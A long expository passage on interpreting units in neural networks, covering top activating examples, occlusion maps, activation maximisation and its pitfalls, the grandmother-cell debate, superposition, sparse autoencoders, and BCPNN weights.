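One can correct for some of this by also looking at inputs that activate the unit moderately, weakly or not at all. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues count this as an advantage of real examples over synthesised ones. In the lighthouse case, a few random inputs with activities near 4 would show that the unit isn't specific to lighthouses.

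Using a single cut-off, such as "all inputs above 5", is less reliable. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that when high activity is rare, most of the inputs above a cut-off may lie only just above it. A small change in the cut-off can then replace many of the examples and suggest a different meaning. They propose weighting inputs smoothly instead. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an image in the natural world and $s(x)$ is the activity it causes, they sample images from

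$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

With $\beta=0$, the images are ordinary, and raising $\beta$ gradually favours those that activate the unit more. With $\beta=1$, an activity of 3 makes an image 7.4 times as likely to appear as an activity of 1 does. In a two-dimensional toy problem, a small shift in the target activity changed the selection 1.3 to 2.2 times as much with a cut-off as with smooth weights. Zhou and colleagues generate their images with a diffusion model (a network that produces images by removing noise step by step), but one could use the same weights to draw real images from a dataset.

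### Averages of aligned inputs

The top inputs can be combined into one picture by cropping each photograph around the point where the unit's activity peaks and averaging the crops. Cropping lines up the features that activate the unit, which may be in different places in different photographs. Features that the crops share stay sharp in the average, while the rest blurs. As with the average inputs of a first-layer unit, the picture also includes anything that tends to accompany those features, even if it doesn't activate the unit itself.

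Averaging fails for the four-pixel unit. The mean of 1010 and 0101 is uniform grey, which is also the mean of the whole dataset, so the unit appears to respond to nothing in particular.

Grouping the inputs first avoids this. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) did this for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each hidden unit, they took the 1,000 photographs out of 50,000 that activated it most and recorded how the unit's whole layer responded to each. They mapped these responses to points in a plane, with photographs that produced similar responses close together, and used k-means to divide the points into ten groups. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group.

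K-means returns as many groups as one asks for, so ten averages don't imply ten triggers. Several may show the same thing.

### Occlusion maps

An occlusion map shows which areas of a particular image the unit depends on. Researchers cover a small square of the image with a plain colour, run the image through the network again and record how much the unit's activity falls. Repeating this with the square in every position produces the map. Zimmermann and colleagues used squares of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath.

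Covering part of the input is the most direct way to tell whether a unit responds to a part or a whole. If we cover either half of 1010 with grey, the activity of the four-pixel unit drops from 2 to 1, so both halves matter. The activity of a unit for left-10 would drop to zero when we covered the left half and would not change when we covered the right. An eye unit and a face unit would also give different maps for the same photograph of a dog.

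The size of the covering square limits the detail of an occlusion map. A 90-pixel square overlaps a trigger 20 pixels wide over a range of about 110 positions, so a small trigger can look large on the map. Small squares can miss a trigger altogether. If either eye is enough to activate a unit, covering one eye at a time changes nothing, and the map is blank around both. It therefore helps to draw maps with at least two sizes of square.

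An occlusion map also applies only to the image it was made from, so a map of 1010 does not show that the unit responds to 0101 too.

### Synthesising an input by gradient ascent

One can also construct an input that activates the unit as strongly as possible, instead of searching a dataset for one. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) traces this method, called activation maximisation, to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009). According to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), they applied it to the hidden layers of networks trained without labels, such as deep belief networks.

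The network's weights stay fixed, and the pixels change. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activity for image $x$, the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\bigl[a(x) - R(x)\bigr]$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. One usually starts from random noise, calculates by backpropagation how a small change in each pixel would affect the expression in brackets, and takes a small step in the direction that raises it:

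$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl[a(x) - R(x)\bigr]$$

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that one has to choose the step size $\eta$ and the maximum number of steps, and that the search may find only a local maximum.

For the four-pixel unit, the result depends on the starting image. Starting from (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), each step raises the first and third pixels and lowers the other two. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the search ends at 1010. Starting from (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), it ends at 0101. Each run shows one whole image and no sign of the other.

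Without the penalty, the search usually finds fine-grained patterns that activate the unit but are unrecognisable. Such restrictions, called regularisation, steer the search towards smoother images. Nguyen and colleagues list several forms, including blurring the image between steps, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) and shifting the image slightly at each step (jitter). Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image favours patterns that activate the unit without depending on the exact position of every pixel. *Feature Visualization* is the best-known regularised version, and most of the tests below use its method.

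Regularisation also affects what the unit appears to detect. Suppose $R$ is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The image 1010 has three boundaries between light and dark, so it scores $2-3\lambda$. The image 1000 has one boundary and gives the unit half as much activity, so it scores $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 1, 1000 scores higher than 1010, and no other image scores higher than 1000. The penalty makes a unit for whole images look like an edge detector. Showing the unit's activity for the synthesised image next to its activity for the top real inputs would reveal the problem, since 1000 produces only half as much activity as 1010.

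### Several triggers behind one picture

Starting the search from different random images may not reveal everything a unit responds to. Erhan and colleagues found that these searches usually produced the same picture. Nguyen and colleagues therefore started from the group averages described above, which often produced different pictures. For the "grocery store" output unit, they got rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a shop seen from a car park.

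The first two layers showed no clear differences of this kind, but from the third layer on, the pictures for a single unit became increasingly varied. One picture for a unit in the sixth layer looked like a turtle merged with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated this unit most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might detect "something underwater". They couldn't tell whether the unit really combined these things or whether their groups had failed to separate them.

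A set of very different synthesised pictures can make a local code look distributed, because the pictures may all show one kind of input, as pictures of red and green peppers do. We may not be able to tell from the pictures alone whether they show one kind of input or several. The grocery store unit, for example, stands for one class by design, but the network labelled some of the pictures synthesised for it as fruit. Synthesising only one picture can also mislead, by making a distributed code look local.

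### How far to trust synthesised images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that one can manipulate these pictures without noticeably changing how a network behaves. They added a small circuit to the network Inception-V1, including a unit trained to distinguish photographs from synthesised images. The circuit passed on the activity of, say, a feather unit when the input was a photograph, and that of a doughnut unit when it was synthesised. Its output therefore responded to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produced a doughnut. With a similar circuit on every output unit, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second network, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

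Few people will meet a network rigged in this way, so the researchers also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They synthesised an image for each output unit, such as the one for cats, and compared the activity it caused in every earlier layer with the activity caused by photographs. A similarity of 1 means that the activity for the synthesised cat resembles the activity for cat photographs as closely as those photographs' activity resembles each other's, and 0 means that it resembles it no more than the activity for photographs of different classes does. The similarity was close to 0 for the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third, so the synthesised images activated the right output unit through largely different earlier units than photographs did. This is strong evidence against using synthesised images to explain how the network processes photographs, although the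 test covered only output units in one network and one method of synthesis.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a unit's highest and lowest activity, and which inputs produce them, does not guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than guessing halfway between the two extremes. This holds if the unit could be any function that a neural network can compute, because two such units can share the same extremes and respond very differently to other inputs.

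Lowering the thresholds of the four-pixel whole-image units made their code distributed, but a perfect image synthesised from a unit's weighted sum would be the same before and after, so it couldn't show whether the code was local or distributed. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always using such images alongside real examples, and only to suggest ideas about a unit, not to confirm them. They add that people can manipulate real examples too.

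### Do the pictures help people predict a unit's response?

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be better at predicting what activates the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that activated a unit most and least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. When they saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people.

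In the 2021 occlusion experiment, participants had to choose which of two partly covered versions of a photograph activated a unit more. They got about 67% right with synthesised example images and about the same with real ones. But they got 60% right with no example images, so neither kind helped much.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks. Real photographs helped participants more than synthesised images in every network. The test photographs were at first the most and least activating ones in the dataset. When the researchers used slightly less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile of activity, accuracy dropped sharply with real examples and fell nearly to chance with synthesised ones. Participants had learned what activates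 a unit most and least, but not how it responds to other images. The units' activities tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak of strong responses, so the milder photographs weren't a different type of case.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that even these scores were too high. They repeated the task for two of the networks but replaced the most activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other, because they could rule out an answer that resembled the least activating examples. When the original scores were measured from these baselines instead of 50%, the order of the two networks reversed.

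Colin and colleagues therefore designed tasks that people couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They tested 377 participants on six recent vision networks, using dictionary features, which combine several units, instead of single units. Participants saw a synthesised image, the nine photographs that activated a feature most, and maps of where in each photograph the activity arose. They either clicked where they expected activity in a new photograph or described the trigger in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median clicking score ranged from 71 to 86 across networks. The examples clearly help people find a trigger within an image, but these scores don't show that people know how strongly other inputs activate the feature.

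Participants felt surest about the features of DINOv2, the network with the lowest clicking score, so their confidence was a poor guide to their performance. Networks whose features were active in smaller areas, as measured by Hoyer's sparseness score, got higher clicking scores. This result is tentative because it comes from only six networks, and Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between concentrated activity and success for single units. If the effect is real, people will find features with confined triggers easier to understand than those with diffuse ones, and a figure showing only units with clear meanings will include too many that respond to object parts.

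### A minimal protocol for one unit

1. Record the unit's activity on at least two different datasets and plot how often each level occurs. Note the share of inputs for which the unit is active.
2. Look at the top nine inputs from each dataset, then at ten random inputs from each of several lower levels, such as around the 99th, 95th, 85th and 50th percentiles. Write down a description of what the unit responds to.
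3. Group the top 1,000 or so inputs by how the layer responds to them, and check whether the groups show one kind of input or several. Estimate how much of the unit's total activity comes from inputs that fit the description.
4. Draw occlusion maps for a few inputs from each group, with two sizes of square, to see whether the unit needs a whole object or only a part.
5. Synthesise images from noise and from the average of each group, with weak and strong regularisation. Treat anything new in them as an idea to test on real inputs.
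6. Test the description on new inputs from the whole range of activity. Ask people to predict which of two inputs activates the unit more, some with the description and some without. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as the difference in accuracy between two such groups. With 100 independent predictions in each group, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance.
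7. Count how many other units in the layer are active for the same inputs, to tell whether the code is local or distributed.

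## Whether a selective unit means a local representation

A unit can respond to only one kind of thing and still belong to a distributed code. The left-10 unit in the four-pixel example detects a single pattern, but every image with that pattern also activates a unit for the other half of the image. Someone who tested the left-10 unit alone would find a clear receptive field and might conclude that the code was local. Psychologists have long argued over whether highly selective brain cells justify that conclusion. Artificial networks are useful evidence because researchers can record every unit.

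### The dispute over grandmother cells

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reviewed recordings from single neurons and argued that they fit local codes better than the distributed codes of most neural network models. Some neurons respond strongly to one familiar face or object and weakly or not at all to others. As Bowers explains the theory in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, a neuron can still respond somewhat to similar things, and the brain identifies a category when the activity of that category's neuron passes a threshold.

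The main reply came in 2010 from Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. McClelland had co-written the 1986 chapter that defined local and distributed representations. He and Plaut point out that the definition applies to the whole pattern of activity an input evokes, relative to a chosen set of items. Their example is a model of reading with a unit for each letter in each position and a unit for each word. The word "time" activates one word unit and four letter units. The unit for an initial T is perfectly selective, but it is also active for "tame" and "tree", so the letter layer is local for letters and distributed for words.

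Even the word units are hard to classify from their activity, because "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue". Plaut and McClelland suggest that Bowers's claim makes more sense if it is about where a network stores its knowledge. The knowledge that the letters of "time" form a word is local in this sense, regardless of the units' activity, because deleting the unit for "time" removes that knowledge while the letter units still represent the letters.

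They also doubted that the recordings showed as much selectivity as Bowers thought. In one study of 850 neurons, a single neuron responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. It may have responded to some detail that only one face in the set had, and nobody knows how it would have responded to faces outside the set. Another group estimated that a familiar item activates about two in a thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. That region has about a billion neurons, so each item would activate about two million of them. The group concluded that each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 items.

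Their best argument is about what a local unit would stand for. When Bowers ate a piece of toast one morning, he had presumably never seen that piece before, so he can't have had a neuron for it. A neuron for toast in general would treat buttered and unbuttered toast alike, although the difference sometimes matters. Adding neurons for subtypes would leave the same problem with finer distinctions. If there were instead a unit for every piece of toast he had ever eaten, and he recognised a new piece by its resemblance to all of them, many units would contribute and the code would no longer be local.

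Bowers answered that the theory covers only familiar categories. There can be a neuron for tulips in general, and one for a particular tulip only if the person can tell it from other tulips. Each tulip could look different because it activates a different set of neurons across all levels of the visual system. This deals with the objection that there aren't enough neurons, but it also means conceding that the brain represents an individual, unfamiliar tulip by a pattern over many neurons. The remaining dispute is whether the brain also has one neuron that stands for "tulip".

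### What evidence could settle it

*Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (Page, 2017) uses a simulation to show that recording more neurons doesn't necessarily help distinguish local from distributed representations. In a much-cited 1996 experiment, Abbott, Rolls and Tovée recorded 14 face-selective neurons in monkeys. The number of faces the researchers could tell apart from the neurons' responses grew exponentially with the number of neurons they used, and they concluded that the code was "truly distributed".

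Page built a network that was local by design, with 110 units that each stored a different face pattern. A unit received more input the closer the current pattern was to its stored one. The units competed, and the first to reach a threshold identified the face, always correctly. Page then applied the 1996 analysis to small groups of units, leaving out the unit for the face being shown. Each extra unit added about 0.23 to 0.4 bits of information, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 for the monkey neurons, and the number of distinguishable faces again grew exponentially with the number of units. A unit for someone's great-aunt responds more to their grandmother than to a wrestler, so it helps tell those two apart even though it represents neither.

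The usual counts of active units also failed. The average of $\mathrm{PR}_1/N$ was 0.85, as if about 94 of the 110 units were equally active for each face. Page still calls the network local because his definition only requires every familiar item to have at least one unit that responds to it more than to anything else. By the 1986 definition, the graded activities form a distributed code, which becomes local only when the competition ends and the network uses the winner alone. Much of the dispute is about whether to describe the network before or after the competition ends.

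Page's favourite positive evidence comes from monkeys that learned pairs of visual patterns. Some neurons responded to both members of a learned pair, and their activity fell as the experimenters altered the patterns. This suggests that the responses were centred on what the monkeys had learned. In contrast, the response of the left-10 unit, which detects a shared part, doesn't peak at any image in the dataset, because its weighted sum keeps growing as the contrast between the first two pixels increases.

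Deleting units would test whether a network stores knowledge locally. If it does, removing an item's unit and any duplicates should destroy the network's knowledge of that item and spare the rest. If the knowledge is distributed, damage should cause a few more errors on many items, as in Hinton and colleagues' word experiment. This test is impractical for a whole brain but easy in an artificial network.

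### When trained networks develop selective units

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained small networks on artificial data and looked for units that perfectly separated one class from the rest. The data had ten classes of 500-bit inputs. Each class had its own block of 50 bits that were always on, and the other 450 bits were random. The standard dataset had 500 inputs. The networks had one hidden layer and had to output a 50-bit pattern for each class, so the output was distributed, like the input. All the networks reached 100% accuracy.

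For a unit that is more active for class $A$ than for the other classes, selectivity is the gap

$$\min_{x\in A} y(x) \;-\; \max_{x\notin A} y(x)$$

where $y(x)$ is the unit's activity for input $x$, between 0 and 1. The researchers counted a unit as a local code if the gap was more than 0.05. This is a strict test, since even the weakest response to a member of the class must exceed the strongest response to any other input. If a unit ranked the 500 inputs at random, the chance of all 50 members of a class coming first would be less than one in $10^{69}$.

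Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units passed. The number peaked in layers of about 1,000 units, and the percentage in layers of about 500. Several changes to the data or the training affected the count:

- It rose when there were fewer examples per class, or when fewer of the random bits were on.
- It fell as the researchers switched off random bits in the class blocks, and reached zero when about 40% of each block was off.
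- It fell drastically when the output layer had one unit per class. The hidden layer has less reason to develop class units if the output layer already provides them.
- It rose with heavy dropout, a training method that temporarily disables a random share of the hidden units.

| Hidden units disabled during training | Average number of selective units | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 | 8–34 |
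| 20% | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 0–125 |

The effect of dropout seems to contradict the idea that distributed codes are more robust to damage. Gale and colleagues suggest that disabling 20% of the units always removes a fifth of the information in a distributed code, whereas a single local unit is unaffected 80% of the time. Duplicate units make a local code more robust still. At 90% dropout there were about seven selective units per class on average, and if each has a 10% chance of being active, at least one is active about half the time.

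These results refute the claim that trained networks never develop local units, but they don't show that the layers used local codes. Most hidden units failed the test, and they were active for the same inputs. The data also contained an unusually easy cue, since a unit can recognise a class from its block alone. The unit's weight image would probably show a confined piece covering a tenth of the input, which would look like a part even though the unit is perfectly selective for a class.

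### Selective units in larger networks

In networks trained on photographs, units that look selective usually fail stricter tests. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examined thousands of hidden units in AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs. On the 721,536 training images that the network classified correctly, no hidden unit perfectly separated one class from the rest.

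Monarch butterflies made up 59 of the 60 images that activated one unit most, but the unit was a poor Monarch detector. Of the 1,241 Monarch images in the dataset, 72 didn't activate it at all. Even with the threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, only about 1% of the images above it were Monarchs. The top images were therefore very misleading about what the unit's activity usually meant.

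(That 1% partly reflects how rare Monarchs are. Other images outnumber them by about 580 to one, so even a good detector would produce many false alarms. The misses are harder to explain away. In the best unit of all, only 8% of the images of its preferred class activated it more than every image of another class did.)

Bowers and colleagues found perfectly selective units in small recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and can hold items in memory. These units appeared when the networks had to remember several words at once, but not when they learned words one at a time. The researchers' explanation is that having a separate unit for each word or letter avoids the binding problem. An image classifier handles one photograph at a time, so it does not face this problem. Gale and colleagues caution that the recurrent networks were also far smaller than AlexNet, which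 could account for the difference in selectivity.

### Composition and superposition

So far "distributed" has covered two quite different ways of sharing units. Olah separates them in the 2023 note published by the AI company Anthropic, using the coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989. With four colours and four shapes, Thorpe's codes compare as follows:

| Thorpe's name | Units needed | What activates one unit | How it shares units |
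|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One shape in one colour | It doesn't |
| Semi-local | 8 | One colour or one shape | Composition |
| Semi-distributed | Fewer than 8 | A few colours or a few shapes | Both |
| Highly distributed | 4 | Half of the objects, with nothing in common | Superposition |

In composition, an object activates one unit for each of its properties. Each unit has a clear meaning, and what a later layer learns about green squares carries over to green circles. In superposition, unrelated things share the same units. The highly distributed code in effect gives each coloured shape a binary number from 0 to 15. The numbers for green objects need not have anything in common, so a later unit can't generally pick out those objects from a weighted sum of the four units' activities.

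Thorpe arranged the codes on a single scale from local to distributed, but Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same patterns. Ten on/off units have 1,024 patterns. If features can occur in any combination, ten features use all of them. If only one feature can be present at a time, the units can represent about a thousand features. Real features often fall between these cases, since many are possible but few occur together. If at most two can be present, 44 features have 991 possible combinations, few enough for each to have its own pattern. A code therefore can't have the full advantages of both strategies, although people often credit distributed codes in general with both.

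In 2010, Plaut and McClelland had drawn a related distinction between how many neurons are active for an item and how unrelated the things that activate a single neuron are, which they called the neuron's perplexity. A rat's hippocampus, for example, uses few neurons at a time, but the same neuron can respond to unrelated places in two very similar environments. Perplexity is low when a code relies on composition and high when it relies on superposition. A selective unit is therefore better evidence that a code lacks superposition than that it is local, because the units of a purely compositional code are also selective.

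### A direction instead of a unit

Superposition with graded activity is easiest to see in a single unit. Let its activity be $h = a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the non-negative strengths of two features that rarely occur together. A later layer can recover $a$ as $\max(0,h)$ and $b$ as $\max(0,-h)$. Both values are exact unless both features are present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that such a decoder recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while a linear decoder always leaves at least half of their variance unexplained. Someone who plotted this unit's weights would see the trigger for $a$ in red and the trigger for $b$ in blue, and might mistakenly think the unit compares them.

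With more units, each feature is a direction in the space of their activities. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates this with three colours and two units:

$$\text{red}=(1,0),\qquad \text{green}=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \text{blue}=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

We can read a colour by taking the dot product of the activities with the colour's direction and setting negative results to zero. Pure red gives 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue, so only red remains. Red and green together give 0.5 each for red and green and −1 for blue, so red and green correctly remain. The method fails when all three are present. Full red with two-thirds each of green and blue produces the activities (1/3, 0), the same as a dark red.

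The first unit is positive for red and negative for green and blue, and the second separates green from blue, so neither stands for a single colour. No choice of weights could give each colour its own unit, because there are three colours and only two units. The same is true of any layer that represents more features than it has units.

The price is interference, since directions that aren't perpendicular affect each other's readings. If $n$ features share $d$ units and every direction has length 1, the largest dot product between two directions is at least

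$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

in absolute value. This is 0.5 for the three colours. For 10,000 features in 1,000 units it is only 0.03, so a reading can tolerate several other active features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves that, for suitable directions, one can recover which features are active even if their number grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, whichever features they are. For random combinations, the number can usually grow in proportion to $d/\log n$, because positive and negative interference tends to cancel.

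A unit can respond to several features without superposition. In the four-pixel example, units with rotated weights mixed features whose directions were perpendicular. Shi and colleagues therefore define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap but a decoder can still recover them.

### Turning directions back into units

If features are directions, one can look for those directions and give each its own unit. A sparse dictionary does this. The most common type is a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train on the recorded activities of a layer instead of on images. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the steps. For a recorded activity pattern $x$, each dictionary feature $i$ gets an activity

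$$f_i = \max\left(0,\; e_i^{\top}x + c_i\right)$$

and the dictionary reconstructs the pattern as $\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$. Here $e_i$ holds the feature's encoder weights, $d_i$ is its direction in the layer, and $c_i$ and $b$ are biases. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features and keeping their activities small. Multiplying each activity by the length of $d_i$ prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.

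A dictionary usually has many more features than the original layer has units, so it can separate features that shared the same units. Researchers can then study each feature as they would a unit, by looking at the inputs that activate it most, sampling its whole range of activity or drawing occlusion maps.

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features. One responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary had learned only from text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), which is less than 0.001% of the dictionary. The code is therefore extremely sparse but still distributed, and the bridge feature is only one of the features that represent a sentence about the bridge.

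The dictionary was also incomplete. It explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity, so up to about a third could be missing, and about 65% of its 34 million features were dead. Shi and colleagues found that dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common interpretability tests. A readable feature may therefore not be one that the network uses.

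### The dictionary's own competition

Different dictionaries find different features in the same layer. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the shape of a feature's receptive field, meaning the set of all activity patterns that turn the feature on.

With the encoder above, the receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The dictionary can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. Suppose three concepts share a direction and differ in strength, with activities of 1, 2 and 3. A flat boundary can separate the first or the last from the other two, but any feature that is on for the middle concept is also on for at least one of the other two.

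A TopK dictionary keeps only the $k$ most active features, as Makhzani and Frey's autoencoder does. Whether a feature is on then depends on how active the other features are, and its receptive field becomes a set of pyramids with their tips at the origin. This shape can separate concepts that point in different directions, even where a single flat boundary can't. But every input gets the same number of active features, whether its concepts need one or ten. Hindupur and colleagues confirmed on artificial data and real networks that dictionaries miss concepts that don't fit their assumptions, and they designed another type, SpaDE, that found some of the concepts the others missed.

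The choice can even determine whether the result looks local or distributed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts dictionaries that treat concepts as directions with dictionaries that treat them as points. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A dictionary of directions can cover the plane of that circle with three features, like the three colours above, and most days will activate two of them. A dictionary of points can place a point at each of the seven days, so that each day activates one feature. The directions resemble parts and the points resemble prototypes, although both dictionaries describe the same network.

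### Are dictionary features easier to interpret?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this in *Local vs Distributed Representations* (2024), using ResNet50, a deep network that classifies photographs. They call single neurons the "local" condition and dictionary features the "distributed" one, although by the 1986 definition a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is part of a distributed code. Their comparison is between two sets of axes for describing the same activity.

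They took 80 neurons from 43 layers. For each neuron, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most, used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the layer's activity for those photographs into ten directions, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then did Borowski and colleagues' task of choosing between two new photographs, with nine strongly activating and nine barely activating photographs as examples. Of the 560 people recruited, 393 passed the attention checks.

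| Experiment | Correct with dictionary features | Correct with single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard task | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Both groups of photographs show similar kinds of object | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Synthesised images added to the photographs | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The second experiment matters most because the advantage of dictionary features didn't shrink even though matching the objects made it harder to succeed by elimination. The advantage was statistically significant in all three experiments and grew with network depth. Removing a dictionary feature also lowered the network's score for the image more than removing a neuron did, except in the earliest block of layers.

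The effect is modest, at five to nine percentage points, and people already did well with single neurons. Colin and colleagues also say that the task measures how well a feature's top photographs go together visually, which is only a loose proxy for understanding the feature. The task doesn't test weaker activity, where the butterfly unit in AlexNet was misleading.

### Separate functions in shared units

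When units each respond to several things, a clear division of labour between parts of the network can also be hard to see. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested for such a division with double dissociation, a standard method in neuroscience. Two functions are separate if damage to one part impairs only the first and damage to another part impairs only the second.

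They applied the test to recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. The researchers first looked for separate sets of units for these two tasks. Then they allowed themselves to rotate the space of activities before dividing it, and finally to stretch it as well. A higher score means a cleaner dissociation:

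| Hidden units' output function | Separate units | After rotation | After rotation and stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (a smooth version of the rectified linear unit) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh (an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing the units that seemed specialised for one task damaged the other so much that the score was zero. The tasks used separate directions, but those directions ran across the same units. An earlier study had looked only at single units and concluded that the tanh networks had no modules.

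Searching for the best rotation makes a separation easier to find, so the researchers measured the damage on data they hadn't used in the search. They also found separate directions for content and style in vision models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. The evidence for these directions is less direct, because it comes from which inputs lie close together along them rather than from damage to the network.

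## Architectures that mix local and distributed codes

Some architectures combine local and distributed codes by dividing a layer's units into groups. Units compete within a group but not between groups, so each group has one active unit, or mainly one, and an image activates about as many units as there are groups. The half-image code for the four-pixel images is a small example, with one group of two units for each half.

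Grouping multiplies the number of patterns a layer can form. Ten groups of ten units can express $10^{10}$ combinations with only 100 units. In general, $N$ units in groups of $M$ can form $M^{N/M}$ combinations:

| Units per group | Groups | Combinations with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ |
| 5 | 20 | $9.5\times10^{13}$ |
| 10 | 10 | $10^{10}$ |
| 50 | 2 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

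The last row is an ordinary local code. At the other extreme, 100 on/off units with no competition have $2^{100}$ patterns.

The extra combinations are useful only if the groups learn different things. Suppose a layer has two groups of two units, and both groups receive the whole four-pixel image. A group that learns alone can do equally well by sorting the images by their left half or by their right half. If each solution is equally likely, both groups sort by the same half in 50% of runs, and the layer then can't distinguish images that differ only in the other half. With four units per group, each group would learn all four whole images, so the second would duplicate the first. Designs of this kind differ mainly in how they prevent this duplication.

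### How BCPNN computes its activities

The Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network (BCPNN) gives each group of units its own patch of the image. The groups are called hypercolumns and the units minicolumns, after the columns of cells in the brain's cortex.

The activity of a minicolumn is meant to be the probability that the minicolumn is the right description of the input. Let $y$ be a minicolumn and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ the pixels its hypercolumn receives. The network assumes that the pixels are independent of each other once the right minicolumn is known, which is the assumption of a naive Bayes classifier. Bayes' rule then gives

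$$P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_N) \propto P(y)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(x_i\mid y)$$

Dividing each factor by $P(x_i)$ changes nothing, because $P(x_i)$ is the same for every minicolumn. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$s_y = \log P(y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{P(x_i,y)}{P(x_i)\,P(y)}$$

This is the weighted sum that an ordinary unit computes. The first term is a bias, which is larger for minicolumns that are often active, and each term in the sum is the weight from one input unit. A softmax over the hypercolumn then converts the sums into activities that add up to 1.

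Each weight is the logarithm of a ratio: how often an input unit and a minicolumn are active together, divided by how often they would be if they were unrelated. If both are active half the time and always together, the weight is $\log\frac{0.5}{0.25}$, or 0.69. The weight is zero if they are unrelated and negative if they are active together less often than by chance. The network keeps running averages to estimate the three probabilities it needs, which are those of the input unit being active, the minicolumn being active, and both being active together. In the 2024 version, each new image moves an estimate a ten-thousandth of the way towards the current value. Learning at each connection therefore uses only the activities of the two units it joins.

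These weights differ from the mean images of simple competitive learning. Suppose a pixel is on in a fraction $q$ of all images and a fraction $p$ of the minicolumn's images. The difference between the "on" and "off" weights, which is the number to draw, is

$$w_{\text{on}}-w_{\text{off}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.9, the pixel is bright in the mean image but blank in the weight image. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.5, the difference in log odds is 2.2. The weights therefore show how a minicolumn's images differ from the average image.

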